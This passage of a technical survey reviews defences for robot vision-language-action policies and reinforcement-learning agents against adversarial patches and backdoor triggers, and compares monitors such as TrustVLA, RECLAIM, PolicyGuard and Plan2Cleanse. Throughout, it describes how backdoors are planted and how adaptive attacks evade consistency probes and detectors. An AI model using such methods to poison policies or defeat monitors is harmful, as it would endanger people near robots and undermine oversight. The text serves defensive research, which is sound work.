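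STAC caught only 12% of the steady failures in the blanket task, where the policy's predictions stayed consistent as it put the blanket in the wrong place. An attacker could use a backdoor to cause the same kind of failure. This is an analogy, since those policies were not poisoned, but STAC uses only the predicted actions and cannot determine why they are wrong.

STAC is most likely to detect a trigger when it first appears. The old chunk contains the normal plan and the new one contains the attacker's, so the distance between them may be large. But a single large distance may not push the total over a threshold calibrated on whole episodes, and an ordinary change of plan also produces one. If the trigger is in the instruction from the start, there is no switch from the normal plan to the attacker's for STAC to detect.

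FIPER may have a similar weakness. An unfamiliar trigger could raise the observation score, but if the policy has learned a definite response to it, the entropy of the policy's actions may stay low. FIPER raises an alarm only when both scores are high, so it would miss this case. Raising an alarm when either score is high would avoid the problem, but when Römer and colleagues tried that rule with their main threshold, it flagged 95% of successful episodes.

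### Averaging the predictions instead

Overlapping chunks can also smooth the motion if the robot averages them, as in the work of Zhao and colleagues. Suppose there are *m* predictions for the current moment, each equal to the correct action $a^*$ plus a bias *b* and some random noise $\varepsilon_i$. With equal weights, their average is

$$\bar{a} = a^* + b + \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\varepsilon_i$$

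Averaging $m$ predictions with independent noise reduces the noise's standard deviation by a factor of $\sqrt{m}$ but leaves a bias shared by all of them unchanged. With 16 predictions, noise of 2 mm shrinks to 0.5 mm while a bias of 1 mm remains, so the robot follows the attacker's offset more precisely than it would without averaging. Averaging weakens a trigger that appears only briefly, because the average includes clean predictions from before and after it. If four of the 16 predictions carry the 1 mm bias, the robot moves 0.25 mm off course.

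*Test-Time Improvement of VLA Policies via Selected Diffusion Noise* (Nguyen, Dao and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that selects one action chunk instead of averaging several, since averaging a left-hand path with a right-hand path could cause a collision. The method samples 12 chunks from the real image and 12 from a copy with the target object masked. It keeps the few real-image chunks that differ most from the masked-image ones relative to how much they differ from each other, then runs the smoothest. With this method, the policy less often closes the gripper on nothing and carries on. Success rates rose by 8% to 10% in simulation and about 18% on a real robot.

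Those gains are on ordinary tasks, and the selection would probably do little against a backdoor. If the trigger affects all 12 chunks, the smoothest one still contains the attacker's actions. The masking step might expose actions that ignore the target object, but it only ranks the candidates, so the robot executes one even if all of them are bad.

### A consistency check under attack

Direct evidence about consistency and attackers comes from a different kind of check. In *Reasoning as a Double-Edged Sword*, Trinh, Akhtar and Azam (2026) tested a "plan–action consistency probe" in simulation on DeepThinkVLA, a VLA model that writes a short plan in words before it acts. Despite its name, the probe compares the plan with the user's instruction. It gives half its weight to whether the two name the same object and the rest to the direction of motion, the state of the gripper and whether the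 plan is well formed.

| Attack | AUROC |
|---|---|
| A different object in the plan | 0.996 |
| The same attack, adapted to hide the wrong object from the probe | 0.493 |
| The same attack, adapted to every part of the probe | 0.259 |
| Gradient-based changes to the camera image, five strengths | 0.551 to 0.692 |

The first result is close to perfect, but the attack changed what the probe weighs most. An attacker who knew about the probe reduced its performance to chance. In full episodes, this adapted attack lowered the success rate by 8 percentage points, as much as the original did, while the share of episodes flagged fell from 98.9% to 5.5%. The probe also flagged 6.3% of clean episodes, so an alarm no longer helped identify an attack. An AUROC of 0.259 means that the attacked plans usually looked more consistent than clean ones. A defender could reverse the probe to catch that version,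 but the attacker could return to the version with an AUROC of 0.493.

The image attacks largely evaded the probe, although they were not designed to. The average consistency score changed by at most 0.022 on a scale from 0 to 1. Trinh and colleagues explain that the plan and the actions depend on the same altered image features, so they shift together.

They then combined the probe with a second detector, which flags actions that lie far from those in clean episodes of the same task. A stronger image attack had cut the policy's success rate to 49.8%. The rate was 42.2% with the combined monitor, but the experiment counted every stopped episode as a failure, so no monitor could have raised it. We can infer from these figures that the monitor stopped about 40% of the episodes that were going to fail, while wrongly stopping 8.5% of clean ones. That tradeoff could be worthwhile if a failure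 might injure someone. Detection became less accurate when the attack also tried to keep the actions looking normal.

The probe takes text as input and STAC compares actions, so these figures do not carry over directly to STAC. In both cases, though, the attacker can influence both sides of the comparison. Successive chunks come from the same weights and nearly the same camera view, so a backdoor or a steady change to the image can shift both chunks in the same direction. STAC is more likely to detect a perturbation that varies from one prediction to the next, and an attacker who knows this can try to keep the perturbation steady. A comparison offers more protection if one side comes from a source the attacker has not compromised, such as joint sensors that record how the arm actually moved.

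## Checking what the robot sees against how it moves

Sensors in a robot's joints measure its pose without using the camera, so a printed patch that an attacker places in the camera's view does not change their readings. A defender can use those readings to calculate where the arm should appear in the image, then check whether the policy's vision model locates it there. For a broader check, the defender can use recent images and executed actions to predict what the camera should show next, and compare that with the actual image. STAC, by contrast, compares two action predictions that depend on the same camera. A mismatch between image and motion suggests tampering, but a bumped camera can also cause one.

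### Predicting the next image

An early version of this idea comes from video games. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies with Visual Foresight*, trained a network on a million frames per game to predict the current frame from earlier frames and the actions taken since. Their detector doesn't compare the predicted and observed frames pixel by pixel. It runs the policy on both and measures how far the action probabilities differ:

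$$D = \lVert \pi(\hat{x}_t) - \pi(x_t) \rVert_1$$

Here $\hat{x}_t$ is the predicted frame and $x_t$ the observed one. If the policy assigns probabilities of 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05 to three actions on the predicted frame, but 0.10, 0.85 and 0.05 on the observed one, then *D* is 1.6 out of a possible 2. When *D* exceeds a set threshold, the agent ignores the observed frame and acts on the predicted one.

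On five Atari games, with half of all time steps under attack, this detector compared favourably with three detectors that examine one image at a time. The distance stayed informative during attacks lasting 200 frames in a row, about 13 seconds of play. Attacks this long also alter the frames the predictor takes as input, but Lin and colleagues argue that a perturbation designed to fool the policy has little effect on the predictor. Their attacker knew the policy's weights but nothing about the defence, so they didn't test a perturbation designed to fool both networks.

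Prediction would probably work less well against a physical object that stays in view than against digital perturbations. Once a patch or a backdoor trigger has appeared in earlier frames, a good predictor will include it in the next one. The policy then chooses the same bad action for the predicted and observed frames, and *D* falls to nearly zero.

Other methods clean every observation without waiting for an alarm. DMBP, the diffusion model-based predictor, trains on unaltered logs and uses past states and actions to remove noise from the current state before the policy receives it. *Forecasting in Offline Reinforcement Learning for Non-stationary Environments* (2025) describes it as robust to random noise and to two kinds of adversarial perturbation, but notes that the number of denoising steps must be chosen by hand to suit the type and size of the noise. That paper deals with sensor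 readings that carry an unknown offset. DMBP used naively depends on knowing the true starting state and underperforms, so the paper's method subtracts a forecast of the offset before applying it. In *Belief-Enriched Pessimistic Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations* (2024), a diffusion model brought altered states closer to the true ones at all three attack strengths tested, but the running time grew with the number of diffusion steps.

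### Locating the arm in two ways

Predicting where the arm will appear is much easier than predicting a whole image. Wang, Li and Xu (2026) based a defence on this in *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency*. (Proprioception is a robot's measurement of its own pose.) They had noticed that patches that work across many tasks tend to distort the model's features for the robot. The model mistakes some patches for a second arm, while others hide the real one.

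The defence needs the camera image, the joint readings, the camera's calibrated position and a 3D model of the wrist, palm and gripper. It projects points on the surface of these parts into the image. The policy's vision encoder divides the image into a grid of small squares called tokens, and every token that contains a projected point belongs to the expected robot region.

To estimate where the vision encoder finds the arm, the defence uses two distributions fitted to clean training images, one for the features of robot tokens and one for background tokens. Each token *k* with features $z_k$ then gets a robot-likeness score:

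$$R_k = D_B(z_k) - D_R(z_k)$$

$D_B$ and $D_R$ are squared distances from the background and robot distributions, scaled by how much the features normally vary. A softmax turns these scores into weights $w_k$ that sum to 1, and the inconsistency score is

$$D_{PV} = \sqrt{\sum_k w_k\, d_k^2}$$

where $d_k$ is the distance from token *k* to the nearest token in the expected region. If all the weight lies on the real arm, the score is zero. If a patch eight tokens away attracts 10% of the weight, the score is √(0.1 × 64), or about 2.5, and if it attracts half, about 5.7.

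Wang and colleagues set the alarm threshold without using any attacks. They added patches of random noise to clean images and chose a threshold that flagged fewer than 5% of the resulting images. In tests on OpenVLA, this threshold flagged 97.8% of attacked frames and 1.7% of clean frames. On π0, it flagged 93.8% of attacked frames and 0.9% of clean frames.

After an alarm, the defence finds the parts of the image that contribute most to the score, excluding the region where the arm should be. It hides the corresponding tokens from the vision encoder one at a time until the score drops below the threshold or it reaches a limit. The policy then acts on what remains. The table gives success rates in LIBERO without and with the defence, from 100 episodes per suite. The Long suite has ten multi-stage tasks.

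| Policy and attack | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, no attack | 78% → 79% | 73% → 73% | 68% → 65% | 53% → 55% |
| OpenVLA, patch that hides the arm | 0% → 64% | 0% → 73% | 1% → 70% | 7% → 42% |
| OpenVLA, image of a second arm | 6% → 67% | 7% → 64% | 2% → 70% | 1% → 40% |
| π0, no attack | 95% → 94% | 95% → 94% | 93% → 94% | 85% → 85% |
| π0, patch that hides the arm | 12% → 84% | 25% → 97% | 40% → 94% | 8% → 82% |
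| π0, image of a second arm | 59% → 83% | 61% → 95% | 36% → 81% | 25% → 73% |

Six other patches gave similar results on OpenVLA. A real robot arm put a toy duck in a bowl in 19 of 20 trials without an attack, 5 of 20 under attack, and 16 of 20 under attack with the defence.

The joint readings helped most against the second arm, which looks natural and is therefore hard to detect from the image alone. The best of five image-only detectors had an AUROC of 0.781 on OpenVLA and 0.713 on π0, compared with 0.974 and 0.950 for the consistency score. For ordinary patches, the consistency score's advantage was small, and on π0 one image-only detector did slightly better.

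Wang and colleagues also tried to defeat their own defence. They trained one set of patches to leave the robot's features intact and another to keep the inconsistency score low. Neither kind of patch could both evade the defence and disrupt the task. As they increased the weight on evasion, the patches became about as harmless as random noise. This is better evidence than most run-time monitors have, but it covers only variants of one attack, on one policy and one suite.

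Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the defence does not cover attacks that change how the policy perceives the target object but leave the arm alone. A patch stuck to the gripper might also escape detection, because tokens inside the expected region add nothing to the score. They tested patches within a token or two of the arm, where AUROC was still at least 0.90, but did not test patches on the arm itself. Rotating the camera by 5 degrees also produced a mismatch, which the score could detect with an AUROC of about 0.95. That is useful for maintenance, but hiding parts of the image would not correct the camera's angle.

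### Repairs that carry over from step to step

The consistency score compares vision with motion at a single moment and discards each repair when the next image arrives. *RECLAIM* (Zhu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) carries repairs forward. To find regions that the policy attends to persistently, it keeps a moving average of the attention map, divides it by how much the attention fluctuates, and discounts regions where the joint readings place the arm and gripper. This leaves up to five suspicious regions.

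For each region, RECLAIM tries nine edits, such as greying it out, blurring it or filling it in from its surroundings, and runs the policy on each edited image. An edit qualifies only if it draws attention away from the region and a different kind of edit leaves the attention elsewhere in a similar pattern. RECLAIM then ranks the qualifying edits by

$$J = \frac{m_0 - m}{m_0} + 0.3\,\frac{\Delta H}{s + |\Delta H|}$$

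Here $m_0$ and *m* are the region's share of attention before and after the edit, $\Delta H$ is the reduction in uncertainty about the policy's next action, and *s* is a scale set using normal images. If an edit cuts a region's share from 40% to 8%, the first term is 0.8. The second term is at most 0.3, so the ranking depends mostly on attention.

RECLAIM runs this full search once every 20 steps. Between searches, it keeps the chosen edit as long as the arm hasn't moved into the edited region and the policy's output remains usable. It also stores up to three recently treated regions for 120 steps, and at the next full search it tests them on the current image alongside the new candidates.

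Zhu and colleagues tested RECLAIM on OpenVLA across all four LIBERO suites, with 240 episodes per patch.

| Condition | Success without RECLAIM | Success with RECLAIM |
|---|---|---|
| UADA patch | 0.00% | 52.92% |
| EDPA patch | 3.33% | 53.75% |
| RFAS patch | 0.00% | 54.58% |
| UPA patch | 8.75% | 38.33% |
| Harmless grey patch | 67.92% | 59.17% |
| No patch | 68.75% | 67.50% |

With RECLAIM, the clean success rate barely changed overall, but on the Long suite it fell from 50% to 30%. This could be chance, since it is a drop from ten successes to six in 20 episodes. But the drop looks real because two harmless patches, one grey and one scrambled, each lowered success by 25 percentage points on the same suite over 60 episodes. A robot with RECLAIM might do worse on long tasks whenever a sticker is in view. The defence also helped little on NORA, another VLA model, where success under the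 UADA patch rose only from 37.08% to 40.12%, compared with 61.25% with no attack.

Wang and colleagues' defence averaged 64% across the four suites against a UADA patch on OpenVLA, with nearly the same clean success rate. The two teams made and placed their patches separately, so the 11-point gap may not reflect a difference between the defences.

RECLAIM's ablations give some evidence that using information across time steps helps. Without the temporal component, success under the UADA patch fell from 52.92% to 4.17%. But this ablation made three changes at once, and the experiment doesn't separate their effects. The defence lost its memory of past regions. It also stopped holding each edit for 20 steps, so the repaired image could change at every step. Finally, the moving average of attention updated at every step, so it covered a much shorter part of the episode. Holding each edit for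 20 steps with the memory switched off would show how much the memory itself contributes.

The patches also stayed at fixed positions in the image throughout each episode, which makes an old repair easy to reuse. A patch on an object that the robot moves would be a harder test. Switching off the discount for the arm and gripper, which uses the joint readings, lowered success by only 2.5 points overall but by nearly 12 points on the Goal suite.

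### Repairing one image at a time

Backdoor triggers pose a different problem, because the fault is already in the policy's weights and the trigger may be an ordinary object. *TrustVLA* (Fu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) looks for signs of a trigger inside the model by computing an uncertainty value for every image token at every layer. With clean images, uncertainty varies across the scene. With triggered images, it is unusually uniform in the later layers and unusually scattered in the earliest. TrustVLA combines these signs into one score, with a threshold set on clean episodes.

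If the score is too high, TrustVLA looks for tokens that gain attention in the model's deeper layers and masks small groups of them, up to 16 tokens, or about 6% of the image. It accepts a mask only if the score returns to its normal range, then fills in the masked part of the image from its surroundings. If no small mask works, the robot stops. TrustVLA doesn't use the joint readings.

Two backdoors, BadVLA and INFUSE, reduced OpenVLA's success rate to zero in every LIBERO suite when the trigger was present. INFUSE also survives further training on clean data. TrustVLA restored the success rate to between 84.0% and 97.6% for BadVLA and between 86.6% and 97.4% for INFUSE. It flagged 3,989 of 4,000 triggered episodes and none of 4,000 clean ones. Recovery was less complete on a real arm, where the trigger, a purple block, cut success to 1 in 30 trials on each of two tasks. TrustVLA raised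 it to 15 in 30 on one task and 24 in 30 on the other. Without the trigger, the same poisoned policy succeeded in 17 and 28 trials.

Fu and colleagues ran a small adaptive test in which the backdoor's training also pushed triggered images towards the normal pattern. TrustVLA still flagged all 50 triggered episodes at each of two settings. The test covered only one suite, so a better attack could still evade detection, and Fu and colleagues do not claim robustness against attackers who imitate the normal pattern while hiding the trigger's location.

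*When Attention Betrays* (Li, Fu and colleagues, 2026) presents Bera, which also repairs single images by reconstructing visual tokens. It looks for tokens whose features lie far from those in successful clean episodes and that also attract unusual attention in deep layers, then uses a trained decoder to redraw that part of the image. On real robots, Bera cut attack success rates from at least 90% to between 3% and 13%, while success on clean inputs fell by at most about 3 percentage points. Preventing the attacker's action was easier than getting the robot to complete its task. With DexGraspVLA, one of the two policies tested, the robot acted correctly in 74% of triggered trials on average, compared with 34% for the best earlier method. A trigger that suited the scene, a red bottle cap, was harder to remove than an obvious pattern.

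Neither method's ablations test a component that uses information over time. TrustVLA's ablations compare ways of choosing the mask, and relying on attention alone lowered average recovery from 88.4% to 74.0%. In Bera's, removing the feature check hurt performance the most. Each of Bera's recordings pairs a single image, taken before the arm moves, with the whole movement that follows, so there is no sequence of images to compare.

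In triggered episodes, TrustVLA searched for the trigger on only 3% to 8% of calls to the policy, yet the robot usually completed the task. The simplest explanation is that TrustVLA finds the trigger once and reuses the mask, although the method as written handles each observation separately.

### What the robot does after an alarm

Stopping is the simplest response, but it turns every false alarm into a failed task. On the Spatial suite, Wang and colleagues' threshold flagged 2.8% of clean OpenVLA frames. If frames were independent, about 94% of clean 100-frame episodes would contain at least one false alarm. Neighbouring frames look alike, so the real share is lower, but a robot that stopped at every alarm would still abandon many clean episodes. Hiding a few tokens instead left the success rate on clean episodes unchanged, despite the false alarms.

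TrustVLA had no false alarms in its main tests, so stopping the robot at each alarm would have caused little disruption. False alarms are more likely when a defender has few clean recordings for setting the alarm threshold. In a separate test of TrustVLA's internal measurements, a threshold based on five clean samples flagged 17% of clean cases, and one based on 40 samples flagged 2.5%.

Repairing the image lets the robot keep working, but it may then act on an image that is partly invented. Locating the area to repair seems to be harder than filling it in. When Fu and colleagues gave TrustVLA the true location of the BadVLA trigger, success averaged 96.1% across the suites, compared with 90.2% when TrustVLA had to locate the trigger itself.

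After an alarm, the robot could also replace its plan through tree search, or shorten its action chunk and take a new image sooner. None of the defences in this section uses a shorter chunk. A shorter chunk would help if the disturbance were brief, such as a reflection or a passing object, because the robot would spend less time following a plan based on a bad image. It would not help if the patch stayed in view, because the new images would mislead the policy in the same way.

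The policy's speed also limits how short a chunk can be. If the robot takes 50 steps a second, and the policy and its monitor need 125 milliseconds per image, the robot can replan at most once every seven steps.

### When detection comes too late

A check that finishes before the policy's actions reach the motors is in time to block them, but it may delay the arm. For example, a robot that runs at 50 steps a second and takes a new image every 25 steps has half a second to check each image and compute the next chunk of actions.

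Fu and colleagues' timings allow an estimate for TrustVLA. On the Spatial suite with BadVLA, the defence added an average of 17.6 milliseconds per call in clean episodes and 49.2 in triggered ones, where 7.5% of calls led to a search. Each search and repair therefore took about

$$\frac{49.2 - 17.6}{0.075} \approx 420\ \text{ms}$$

The table converts this and RECLAIM's measured times into control steps. The hardware differed, so the figures allow only a rough comparison of the two methods' running times. Wang and colleagues call their defence lightweight but give no timings.

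| Work on one image | Time | Steps at 50 a second |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA with TrustVLA's monitor | 125 ms | 6 |
| The same, with a search and repair | about 545 ms | 27 |
| OpenVLA with RECLAIM, between full searches | 263 ms | 13 |
| OpenVLA with RECLAIM, full search | 5,854 ms | 293 |

TrustVLA's monitor fits easily into 25 steps, but its repair misses that deadline by two steps. The robot could cover the gap with unused actions from its previous chunk. RECLAIM's full search takes almost six seconds. Zhu and colleagues emphasise its average of 549 milliseconds per step, about twice OpenVLA's normal time, but a robot still has to handle the full pause whenever a search runs. If the arm kept moving during the search and drifted by 1 mm per step, it would end up 29 cm off course. LIBERO pauses its simulation while the policy computes, so these delays don't affect the success rates.

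RECLAIM's schedule can cause a further delay. If a patch appears just after a full search, the policy acts on the untreated image for up to 19 steps before the next search begins. At 263 milliseconds per step, this takes about five seconds, and the search takes almost six more. The patches in Zhu and colleagues' tests were present from the start, so their results don't cover this case.

With a chunked policy, missing a single attacked image can be enough to cause a collision. Wang and colleagues' detector missed about 6% of attacked frames on π0. If the robot executes 25 steps after a miss, it follows the attacker's plan for half a second before the next check. An arm moving at 50 cm a second travels 25 cm in that time.

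The camera usually keeps recording while the robot carries out a chunk of actions. Wang and colleagues' score requires only the vision encoder and the joint readings, so a monitor could check those images and stop the arm partway through. At 30 images a second, a half-second chunk would give the monitor about 15 more chances to catch the attack, although a detector that misses the attack in one image is more likely to miss it in the next.

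## Finding backdoors from a policy's behaviour over episodes

A backdoor's trigger can be a series of movements that isn't visible in any single image. *PolicyCleanse* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2023) studied such triggers in two-player games such as simulated sumo wrestling. The policy plays normally until its opponent makes the triggering movements, none of which looks suspicious alone, and then starts to fail. For a robot arm, the trigger might be a person reaching across the table twice. TrustVLA looks for a small suspicious region to mask in the current image, so it would probably miss this trigger.

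To find an unknown trigger of this kind, a defender has to search an enormous space. Each action of the simulated humanoid in these games consists of 17 numbers, so a ten-step sequence has 170. Even if each number could take only two values, there would be about 10⁵¹ ten-step sequences, and the defender doesn't know how long the trigger is. The damage also takes time to show, so Guo and colleagues found it hard to recognise a triggered policy at its first step and safer to look at its total reward after 40 steps or more.

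Most research on these triggers comes from reinforcement learning. The experiments in this section used video games, simulated bodies and a simulated mobile network. None used a VLA model or a physical robot.

### What the earlier defences need

| Defence | How it works | What the defender needs |
|---|---|---|
| PolicyCleanse | Trains an opponent to make the policy lose, then retrains the policy on what it finds | A simulator with rewards, and the weights for retraining |
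| BIRD | Looks for a change to the observations that the policy's value function rates highly but that lowers the real reward, then retrains | The weights, the value function and a clean environment |
| Projection onto a safe subspace | Strips from each observation whatever clean observations do not contain | A sample of clean observations |
| SHINE | Reconstructs the trigger and retrains the policy to ignore it | The weights and complete episodes from a poisoned environment |
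| Neuron-activation monitoring | Looks for unusual activity inside the network | The network's internal activations and clean data |

PolicyCleanse searches for a backdoor by training an opponent and rewarding it whenever the policy under test loses reward. The opponent acts for 10 or 40 steps, depending on the game, then stands still for 50 steps while the damage accumulates. Guo and colleagues tested 50 backdoored and 50 clean agents in each setting. They correctly distinguished all the backdoored agents from the clean ones by repeating the search from several random starting conditions.

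*BIRD* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2023) detects backdoors using the value function, a network that many reinforcement learning methods train alongside the policy to estimate future reward. An attacker who plants a backdoor by falsifying rewards also corrupts this estimate, making it high when the trigger is present. BIRD searches for a change to the observations that maximises the estimate, then applies that change and measures the real reward. It classifies the policy as backdoored if the real reward falls by at least 90% of the largest possible difference.

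In You-Shall-Not-Pass, a game in which one humanoid tries to get past another, BIRD's retraining raised the win rate with the trigger present from 16.5% to 46.7%. The same policies won 52.8% of games without the trigger. Detection was less reliable in this game than on a StarCraft task, with an F1 score of 0.667 compared with 1.0. The F1 score accounts for both missed backdoors and false alarms, and 1 is perfect. BIRD would need adapting to check most VLA models, because they are behaviour-cloned and so have no value function.

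Projection, which Bharti and others proposed in 2022, leaves the policy alone and cleans its input. The defender collects clean observations and finds the subspace that contains nearly all their variation. If *P* is the projection onto that subspace, *s* the true state and *f* the trigger's contribution, then

$$P(s + f) = Ps + Pf \approx s$$

as long as *f* lies entirely outside the subspace, so that *Pf* = 0. *ORAN-DEFEND* (2026) applies the idea to controllers of mobile networks, with triggers that may depend on the whole observation history. It reports full recovery from as few as eight clean states, but it assumes that the trigger lies outside the subspace. An ordinary object in an ordinary place would probably lie partly inside it. An opponent's movement changes the true state itself, so projection has nothing false to remove.

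Measurements of how much reward projection loses differ widely. In Chen, Guo and colleagues' tests, it lost between 46% and 63% of the reward on four clean Atari games. *Plan2Cleanse* (Chen, Chin and colleagues, 2026) reports losses of only 3% on Pong and 6% on Breakout, but it used shortened episodes, which leave less time for losses to build up. For both projection and BIRD, its results with the trigger are also identical to those without it, including the standard deviations, so the table may not contain separate measurements.

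In 2024, Vyas, Hicks and Mavroudis designed a method that monitors neuron activations to detect triggers that look normal, which projection handles worst. SHINE, published by Yuan and others the same year, covers triggers that are either patches or opponents' movements. But Chen, Chin and colleagues could not reproduce SHINE's published Atari results, even with the official code and advice from its first author.

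### PolicyGuard: scoring one step at a time

Guo and Huang (2026), in *PolicyGuard*, set out to detect a triggered step as it happens, using only the states and actions. (*BehaviorGuard* (2026) also proposes an online defence.) The defender first runs the policy in an environment known to contain no triggers and records 20,000 episodes of up to 200 steps each. A recurrent network processes each episode in order. At step *t*, it combines the encoded state $z_t$ and the action $a_t$ with a summary of everything before them:

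$$h_t = \mathrm{GRU}([z_t, a_t],\, h_{t-1})$$

A gated recurrent unit (GRU) is a standard neural network for sequences. It can encode the same state and action differently after different histories, so the method can respond to a series of events.

Guo and Huang then fit a Gaussian process to the encoded episodes. This is a statistical model that gives a variance with every prediction, small near its training data and larger further away. It learns to predict the final reward, but the detector uses only the variance. To save computation, the model summarises its training data with a limited set of representative points. The score for a step is

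$$U_t = k_{tt} - \mathbf{k}_t^\top K^{-1}\mathbf{k}_t + \mathbf{k}_t^\top K^{-1}\Sigma K^{-1}\mathbf{k}_t$$

Here $\mathbf{k}_t$ lists the step's similarity to each representative point, *K* holds the similarities among those points, and Σ is the uncertainty that remains at them after training. Similarity falls from 1 towards 0 with distance. With a single representative point, the formula reduces to

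$$U = 1 - k^2(1 - \Sigma), \qquad k = \exp\!\left(-\frac{d^2}{2\gamma^2}\right)$$

where *d* is the distance to the point and γ sets the scale. If Σ is 0.05, a step right at the point scores 0.05, a step at distance γ scores 0.65, and one at 2γ scores 0.98.

The model also compares whole episodes, which is a problem partway through one, because the rest of it hasn't happened. PolicyGuard fills the gap with pseudo-trajectories, which join the steps observed so far to the remaining steps of clean reference episodes:

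$$\tilde{X}^{(i)} = \{x_1, \dots, x_t,\ \tilde{x}^{(i)}_{t+1}, \dots, \tilde{x}^{(i)}_T\}$$

At step 40 of a 200-step episode, each pseudo-trajectory has 40 observed steps and 160 borrowed ones. PolicyGuard computes the variance at step 40 in each and averages the middle half of the results. Guo and Huang found that detection got worse with fewer than 64 pseudo-trajectories. The encoding $h_t$ depends only on the past, so the borrowed steps affect only the part of the score that compares whole episodes.

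Guo and Huang tested PolicyGuard on three Atari games, where the trigger was a small patch on the screen, and on four two-player games with simulated bodies, where the trigger was a sequence of the opponent's actions. They compared it with several detectors, including STRIP, a method from image classification that blends each input with other images and checks whether the output stays suspiciously constant. Each attack also had a "hard-coded" version, in which the backdoor was a separate rule attached to a clean policy. The table gives average AUROC.

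| Detector | Patch | Opponent's actions | Patch, hard-coded | Opponent's actions, hard-coded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STRIP | 0.900 | n/a | 0.482 | n/a |
| PolicyCleanse | n/a | 0.718 | n/a | 0.503 |
| SHINE | 0.819 | 0.796 | 0.826 | 0.810 |
| PolicyGuard | 0.856 | 0.859 | 0.868 | 0.878 |

STRIP did better on learned patch backdoors, but it failed on hard-coded ones and needs the policy's action probabilities. PolicyGuard beat SHINE on average, although SHINE could use complete episodes. SHINE was slightly ahead on the learned backdoor in one of the four two-player games, Run-To-Goal with ant-like bodies.

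These scores measure early detection, because Guo and Huang took their attacked examples only from the first four steps after the trigger. They observed that a backdoored agent usually needs at least seven bad steps in Atari, or ten in the two-player games, before it fails, so an alarm could come before the agent fails. Against a newer attack, PolicyGuard caught 75% of triggered steps on Pong and 80% on Breakout. Its false positive rate was about 10% per step, which would produce many false alarms in a long clean episode. PolicyGuard only detects attacks, so the developer has to decide what the agent does after an alarm.

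### Is triggered behaviour always unfamiliar?

PolicyGuard can work only if a triggered step lies further from the clean data than a normal one. Guo and Huang give a theorem that triggered steps score higher on average, but one of its conditions is that the triggered encoding is further from the representative points by some margin, so it assumes most of what a defender would want to know.

The proof also assumes that a step further from every representative point has a higher variance, which can be false when the points are close together. Suppose two points have a similarity of 0.9 to each other, and ignore the last term of the formula. A step with similarities of 0.90 and 0.90 to them has a variance of 0.15, while a step further from both, with similarities of 0.85 and 0.60, has a variance of 0.13. The score is still a sensible measure of unfamiliarity, since steps far from all the data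 have high variance, but the support for PolicyGuard comes from the experiments rather than the proof.

In those experiments, the backdoors made the agent lose quickly or take inappropriate actions, which makes them easier to detect. The opponent's trigger actions were sampled randomly and the patches were random pixels, so both were probably unlike anything in the clean episodes. Because PolicyGuard's input includes the state as well as the action, it may be detecting partly the unusual triggers. Testing a clean policy with the same triggers would help show how much of the detection depends on the triggers rather than the policy's behaviour.

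The adaptive attacks are a harder test of the assumption. In two of the two-player games, the attacker kept the harmful actions close enough to normal ones that their variance matched that of clean play. The backdoor failed at the usual poisoning rate of 20% and again at 40%. At higher rates it began to work, but the policy won fewer normal games and its variance under the trigger rose well above the clean level. In Breakout, Guo and Huang chose a patch to minimise the detector's score, then refitted the detector on the new policy's behaviour. The refitted detector's AUROC was 0.837, compared with 0.869 for the ordinary patch. The attacker had optimised against the old detector, so this is a weaker test than one in which the attacker anticipates the refit.

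These results suggest that it is hard to lose a wrestling match quickly while moving normally. An attack on a robot may not require abnormal movement. An arm that smoothly picks up the wrong cup makes movements that are common in clean data and wrong only given the instruction, so PolicyGuard cannot distinguish this from correct behaviour if the recurrent network doesn't receive the instruction. A bias of 1 mm per step would also start very close to clean behaviour, though the growing offset might eventually become unusual. Detection is more promising for the frozen SmolVLA arm, because a network that encodes history could recognise the long stillness as unusual.

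A detector can also mistake harmless behaviour for a backdoor because the behaviour is unfamiliar. PolicyGuard's performance fell considerably when Guo and Huang added random noise with a magnitude above 0.2 to the states. For a robot, a new tablecloth or a differently shaped mug could reduce the detector's performance in a similar way.

### Plan2Cleanse: searching for the trigger

Plan2Cleanse makes the backdoor show itself in a simulator before deployment. It treats detection as a game in which an adversary chooses events and the policy responds. The search looks for the sequence of events $e_1, \dots, e_T$ that does the most damage:

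$$\max_{e_{1:T}}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\gamma^{t-1}(-r_t)\right]$$

Here $r_t$ is the policy's reward at step *t*, and γ ≤ 1 discounts later rewards. In a two-player game, the events are the opponent's actions. The search doesn't need the policy's weights or any clean data.

Trying sequences at random would waste most of the effort, so Chen and colleagues use Monte Carlo tree search, a planning method best known from programs that play Go. Each node of the tree is a state of the simulation, and each branch is an event. The search follows promising branches to the edge of the tree, adds a new event, runs the policy forward and records the damage. It then passes the result back up the tree:

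$$Q(s,e) \leftarrow -r + \gamma \max_{e'} Q(s', e')$$

*Q* is the greatest damage found so far after event *e* in state *s*, and $s'$ is the state that follows. Suppose the discount factor γ is 0.9. Event A does no immediate damage but allows a second event that lowers the policy's score by 5 points, while event B lowers the score by 1 point immediately and leads to no further damage. A has a value of 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 and B has a value of 1, so the search puts more effort into A. This lets it build a trigger whose early steps look harmless.

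An opponent's action is a list of continuous numbers, so the search can't try every action. Some of the time, it samples a new action from anywhere in the allowed range. Otherwise, it samples from the region closer to the most harmful action found so far than to any other action it has tried. Such regions shrink as the search tries more actions, so its samples concentrate around the most harmful ones.

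A sequence might cause damage by chance, so Plan2Cleanse replays each candidate to confirm that it reliably causes the failure. The criterion for failure depends on the task. The humanoid must fall over, the ant-like body must lose far more reward than it does against 500 random sequences, and in the mobile network the trigger must disrupt another user's previously stable connection.

Chen and colleagues trained ten backdoored policies for each environment and ran the search with 500 random seeds, allowing up to 1,000 episodes per seed. The table gives the share of seeds that produced a working trigger.

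| Environment | Random search | PolicyCleanse | Plan2Cleanse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 3.0% | 60.9% | 99.7% |
| Ant | 58.6% | 59.5% | 94.6% |
| Network, backdoor easy to activate | 1.3% | 94.9% | 93.6% |
| Network, moderately easy | 2.0% | 48.4% | 90.6% |
| Network, rarely activated | 1.5% | 12.1% | 73.5% |

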